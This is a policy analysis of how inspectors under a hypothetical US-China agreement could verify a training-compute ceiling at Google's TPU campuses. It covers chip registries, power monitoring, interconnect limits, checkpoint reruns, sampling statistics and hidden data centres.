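Huawei's integration hardly matters to the US government. When Huawei sells chips to DeepSeek, both companies have records of the sale, but BIS can't demand them from either company. ChinaTalk's supply-side study says Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without better data, and splitting Huawei into a chip seller and a cloud company wouldn't provide that data.

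Huawei's integration matters more to the Chinese government, which is in roughly the same position as the US government with Google. It can demand the logs of a Pangu training run but has no bill from an outside cloud company to check them against. An integrated developer's home jurisdiction therefore largely determines which government can ask for its records, and integration affects how well that government can verify them.

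Other governments also have some influence over companies that want access to their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act, but a company that doesn't need European customers can avoid questions under the Act. Huawei's license for the openPangu models it released in 2025 forbids their use in the European Union.

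## Verifying an integrated developer's compute under an international agreement

China has no legal power to demand the logs of a Gemini training run, and the United States has no legal power to demand Huawei's. An international agreement could give each country the right to check the other's data centers. No such agreement on AI exists, but researchers have described in some detail what one might require and how inspectors could verify compliance.

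The usual proposal is a ceiling on training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set size, and mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting point. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four set a fixed ceiling, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

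Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Chinese inspectors visited a hypothetical Google campus with 100,000 Ironwood TPUs to check compliance. The limit would be severe for Google, which probably exceeded it in 2023 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 1.5 million chip-hours on these chips.

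The campus has 216 million chip-hours every 90 days. Inspectors would be looking for a forbidden run that uses about 0.7 percent of them, which 700 TPUs could complete in that time. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy 70 percent of the campus for the same 90 days and would be far harder to hide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to check such a rule. It covers only workloads that occupy thousands of chips for months. On current TPUs, a workload at a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP is already too small to need that many chips for that long, and each new generation of chips reduces the requirement further.

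### Counting the chips

Google would first declare how many accelerators it had, of which models, and where. Inspectors would use a chip registry to compare the declaration with the number of TPUs that TSMC and the packaging firms had produced. They would also want to know what happened to old chips. If Google claimed to have scrapped 38,000 Ironwoods, about 1 percent of its fleet, but secretly kept them, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 40 hours.

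Inspectors would then visit the campus. An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips, so there would be about 1,560 racks. A small team could count them in a day or two and open a random selection to check serial numbers. Cameras and monitors at the exits would show whether chips came or went between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects governments could set up a registry and inspections within a year, and monitoring of the exits within two. It cites the START nuclear arms treaty, which had rules for this kind of continuous monitoring. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also check a nuclear plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers.

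Google is well suited to this part of the process. It has few sites for a company of its size, it fills them with a handful of standard rack types, and its central inventory gives inspectors a list to check. At a typical cloud company, inspectors would have to recognize servers from several makers. But Google also has about 1.3 million GPUs, by Epoch AI's estimate, so its fleet isn't entirely uniform. TPUs now also go to buildings owned by other companies. Inspectors would need access to those buildings too, because otherwise Google could send chips to a friendly customer and use them there.

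### Telling training from other work

Inspectors can count every chip and still not know what the chips are being used for. When the operator cooperates, software can often recognize training from power use and network traffic, as it can at a cloud provider. Ansari pointed out that nobody had systematically tested this method against an operator who disguises the work, and that no published study gave an error rate for detecting training from power use.

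Researchers have since started on the problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an operator who tries to hide training from a power meter, but tests its methods on simulated data for lack of real recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the current supplied to Nvidia's chips. Inspectors at a Google campus would need new recordings, because the power use of Google's TPUs may differ considerably from that of GPUs during the same job.

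Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could defeat simple methods of classifying workloads as training or inference. For example, it could make a training run look like inference by slowing it down by 20 percent, and would readily accept the delay. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would watch Google run an approved job, record its power use and network traffic, and later check that the machines still behaved the same way. Google's uniform fleet would help, since one recording might serve for thousands of identical racks. However, a new version of Gemini or of Google's software could change these measurements, and the inspectors would then have to re-examine the code.

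Google also uses TPUs for much more than Gemini. The same campus may rank search results, recommend videos and train models for cloud customers, and software can move capacity between these uses. Much of the training would be legal, because companies like Google keep retraining the smaller models behind search and advertising. Detecting training therefore isn't enough to show a violation. Inspectors have to establish that several small runs aren't parts of one large run, for instance by checking whether one run started from the weights another produced.

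Housing Search, Cloud and Gemini in separate buildings would make inspection simpler, but Google would lose some of the efficiency of sharing machines. Cloud customers also create a legal problem, because Google can't simply show a customer's code, such as Anthropic's, to a foreign inspector. Non-AI work would give inspectors less trouble at a TPU site than at a GPU site. Scientists use GPUs for physics simulations and many other calculations, which need their own verification methods. TPUs are less versatile, so Google could more easily agree to run such work on ordinary processors.

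### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the constant exchange of updates in an ordinary large training run. Inspectors could check the networking equipment without seeing any code. A group of 128 Ironwood chips would need about 490 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

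Inspecting the cables isn't enough to verify how TPUs are connected. Google builds its pods from blocks of 64 chips and joins the blocks through optical switches with mirrors that software can move. An inspector might see groups of 128 chips in the morning, and Google could join them into a much larger cluster by the afternoon without changing any cables.

The switches are also a convenient place for inspectors to work, because the fast links between blocks run through them. In the TPU v4 generation, 48 switches connected a pod of 4,096 chips. Inspectors could have Google disconnect the fibers at the switches, then seal the connectors and monitor them with cameras. Google would lose much of the advantage of a large pod, even for permitted work. Scher and Thiergart warn that strict limits might allow text but not images or video.

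The limits will weaken if developers get better at training over slow connections. Six groups of 128 Ironwoods have enough raw speed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a small improvement in such training could make a low ceiling hard to enforce this way.

### Rerunning recorded work

Inspectors can also ask Google to prove that its machines did what it says they did. During a training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Google would keep the checkpoints, training data and code. Inspectors would then choose two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one, and see whether they arrived at the later one. For inference, they would pick some recorded requests and run the model on them again.

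A developer could try to cheat by writing training code that copies the expected weights out of the "data". Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require a random order for the training data, check that the code has the normal structure of a training program, and test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned the data it supposedly saw. Researchers have tested these defenses only to a limited extent. Requiring a random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training.

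The inspectors need machines they can trust for the reruns, which are hard to find when the chips are TPUs. A hidden feature in Google's chips might detect a rerun and return the expected answer. Google's compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, could do something similar. Google publishes much of this compiler, called XLA, but not the part that generates the final TPU instructions.

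TPU sales make this problem a little easier. Until 2026 inspectors would have had to get their TPUs from Google, but now they could pick some at random from deliveries to Oracle or Meta. Google could then tamper with the inspectors' chips only by tampering with its customers' chips too. China's inspectors would need an exemption from US export controls. Google could also convert its code to run on Nvidia chips that the inspectors already trusted. Simulating a TPU on trusted processors is possible in principle, but an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the computational overhead of simulating AI chips at around 10,000 times.

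A rerun of the converted code on Nvidia chips would match the TPU's result only approximately, and inspectors would have to decide how large a difference was suspicious. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, largely because of how specialized circuits add up long series of numbers.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce GPU inference bit for bit if they know the original job's hardware setup, software versions and model weights, how the work was split between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. An integrated developer can supply this information more easily. Google could provide all of it for a Gemini job on TPUs, while a developer renting Nvidia chips might need help from Nvidia and the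 cloud company.

An exact match might also require the same layout of chips. In that case, inspectors would need 9,216 trusted TPUs to repeat a job that had filled an Ironwood pod. Those chips would cost about $110 million at Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 each. Inspectors could check smaller jobs for much less.

### What 300 random checks can find

Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. Suppose Google divides the campus's work over 90 days into 100,000 equal units and logs what each one did. If 1 percent of the entries are false, they conceal 2.16 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors pick 300 units at random and rerun them. Their chance of finding at least one false entry is:

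1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A smaller share of false entries is much harder to find:

| False entries | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Over 99.9 percent | About 60 |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | About 3,000 |

The size of the log hardly affects the chance of finding a false entry. If 1 percent of the entries in a log of 10 million units were false, 300 checks would still have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Google also wouldn't gain by spreading the same forbidden run over ten equal campuses, as long as inspectors checked 300 units at each. Only 0.1 percent of the entries would be false, but inspectors would make 3,000 checks in total.

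The work is also affordable. The 300 units total 648,000 chip-hours, so 300 TPUs could in principle repeat them all in 90 days. Those chips would cost about $3.6 million.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors always recognize a false entry when they rerun it. If forged entries fooled them half the time, their chance of catching Google would fall from 95 to 78 percent. The inspectors could also wrongly accuse an honest company. If rounding differences made 1 percent of genuine units look wrong, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms.

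### Work that Google never logged

Suppose all 100,000 entries are true, but Google left another 1,000 units of the campus's work out of the log. The inspectors could rerun every entry and find nothing wrong. Sampling only checks the work that was logged, so it can't show that the log is complete.

To test that, the inspectors need a separate measure of how much the chips worked. Baker and colleagues call the comparison compute accounting. The inspectors count the hours during which the chips were active, perhaps with a sealed power meter on each rack, then work out how many of those hours the logged work needed:

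chip-hours explained = logged operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilization)

The inspectors have to assume the best achievable utilization because Google might otherwise finish the declared work quickly and use the spare time for something else. This assumption can make an honest company look suspicious. If Google ran everything at 40 percent and the inspectors thought 50 percent was possible, the log would account for only 80 percent of the chip-hours. The other 43 million would be enough for about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP at this campus but not one of 10^25. With ten such campuses, they couldn't rule out 10^27 either.

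More precise measurements would help, but their precision is limited. When training Llama 3, Meta found that its chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which is more than the 0.7 percent of the campus's work that the inspectors are looking for. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a given record of power use allows. That limit depends on the physical properties of the chip, which Google knows much better than any inspector.

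Inspectors may also find it harder to judge what utilization is achievable on TPUs than on Nvidia chips, for which many companies have published figures. Anthropic and Meta could tell inspectors what utilization they achieve on the TPUs they use, which is another way Google's outside customers make its internal use easier to check.

Inspectors could also use the data going in and out of a campus as evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could then check whether the logged jobs account for that traffic. At Google, the traffic might also include training data moving between sites on the Virgo network, so inspectors might notice a run split between campuses. But a run contained within one campus might send out very little until it finished.

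### Sites that nobody declared

These checks fail if the forbidden run takes place somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement with a low ceiling. Satellite images can reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual. In the one study Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and looks like any other building with air conditioning.

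At 8 bits and 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days but need four years to reach 10^27. The 10-megawatt limit allows more computing every year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator who deliberately hides a site could conceal even 100,000 H100s, though it would be difficult.

It is easier to trace who owns AI chips than to find the data centers that house them. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to their owners but had located the data centers for only 15 percent. If TSMC's TPU production figures matched the number of TPUs at Google's declared sites to within a few thousand, any hidden Google site would have to be small.

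A secret site would also need staff, who might report it to inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that the paper on the first Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors. They recommend that employees visit the inspectors' office regularly so that nobody can tell which of them reported something. A hidden TPU site would have to rely heavily on Google's own engineers, since fewer outsiders know how to run the machines. Baker and colleagues caution that a government could confine the secret to a small, loyal group, and that AI may reduce the number of people such a project needs.

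### How soon inspectors could do this

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to prepare. Their times assume strong political support.

| Method | Estimated time | What TPUs change |
|---|---|---|
| Registry, counting and inspection | Less than a year | Few sites and rack types help |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Less than a year | Inspectors must control the optical switches |
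| Comparing power and traffic with approved jobs | Less than two years | Needs new recordings on TPUs |
| Rerunning a sample of work | One to five years | Needs trusted TPUs and access to the compiler |
| Secure processors that monitor the chips | Two to five years | Probably needs Google's help |

Two years later, some of the shorter timelines have passed, and no government has set up such a system. Research on the harder methods has advanced, but Baker and colleagues still listed trusted clusters, sensors and tests for fake reruns among the open problems in 2025. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews the methods closest to ready.

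### Protecting trade secrets and military work

Inspectors need records that include Google's most valuable secrets. A rerun requires the model's weights, training data and code, which Google would be very unlikely to give to Chinese officials. Baker and colleagues propose running the checks in a small data center with two layers of security. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, so Google couldn't tamper with the test. Google would control the surrounding rooms and everything that left the building. Any amount of data could go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests a similar arrangement, in which the countries would build and guard neutral data centers together.

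With guarantee processors, a developer might not need to hand over the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors could produce "receipts" for each piece of work and combine them into a short summary for the inspector. But if inspectors had to study Google's TPU and its compiler in order to trust them, their report could be very useful to Huawei.

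Meters and cameras could also be used to spy, so Baker and colleagues propose that both countries approve a single simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site while Google's staff watched.

Military work needs stricter treatment because even the amount of computing may be secret. One possibility is to let a government keep some isolated groups of 128 TPUs that inspectors never open. Inspectors would check only the number of groups and their outside connections. This would be reasonably safe if the agreement's ceiling were high, but if it were low, a government could do a great deal with a few dozen groups if it found a way to link them. A list of data centers could also serve as a list of targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other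 where their nuclear bases were.

### Inspectors now, better hardware later, or neither

Scher and Thiergart favor having inspectors and simple equipment ready first. They argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors do not need a new chip if they can enter the building, watch the network switches and read some of the code. If other methods fail, they can have everything switched off and confirm that the machines draw no power. A shutdown is hard to fake, but it would be expensive for Google, whose campuses also serve Search and paying customers.

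Petrie and Aarne put more weight on secure hardware. They doubt that rival countries could find an organization they all trust to look so deeply into their AI programs, and they prefer chips that prove compliance without revealing anything else. Such hardware would be much less intrusive and could keep checking between visits. But the UN board found that experts disagreed on whether it could work between governments. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Waiting for it would also leave the millions of TPUs already in use unchecked, unless engineers could add it to existing machines.

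Waiting for the hardware is risky even if it eventually works. Ansari argues that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may end before the technology is ready.

Others question whether governments would accept any of this. The UN board expects that some would see verification as a threat to their security or as interference in their domestic affairs. The technical studies mostly set this objection aside. Koopmanschap and Barten don't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, while Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. START shows that bitter rivals can admit each other's inspectors, but the missile bases they inspected didn't handle the daily business of millions of private customers, as an integrated developer's data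 centres do.

The skeptics seem right about the present. If conditions changed, inspectors and simple devices could probably verify a ceiling of around 10^27 FLOP at a single Google campus, but verifying it across the whole company would require better accounting. Nobody has yet shown a reliable way to verify a ceiling of 10^25, whether or not the chips are TPUs.

The UN board also discusses a less intrusive arrangement, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider confirms the notification before supplying the chips. Google is both the developer and the compute provider for Gemini, so it would be confirming its own notification.

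Before any government agreed to admit inspectors, Google could keep the checkpoints and logs of its large training runs in sealed storage and give an outside body a cryptographic digest of each file, which would expose any later change. If an agreement were later reached, inspectors could sample from years of past runs. The digests wouldn't show whether Google had left a run out of the records.
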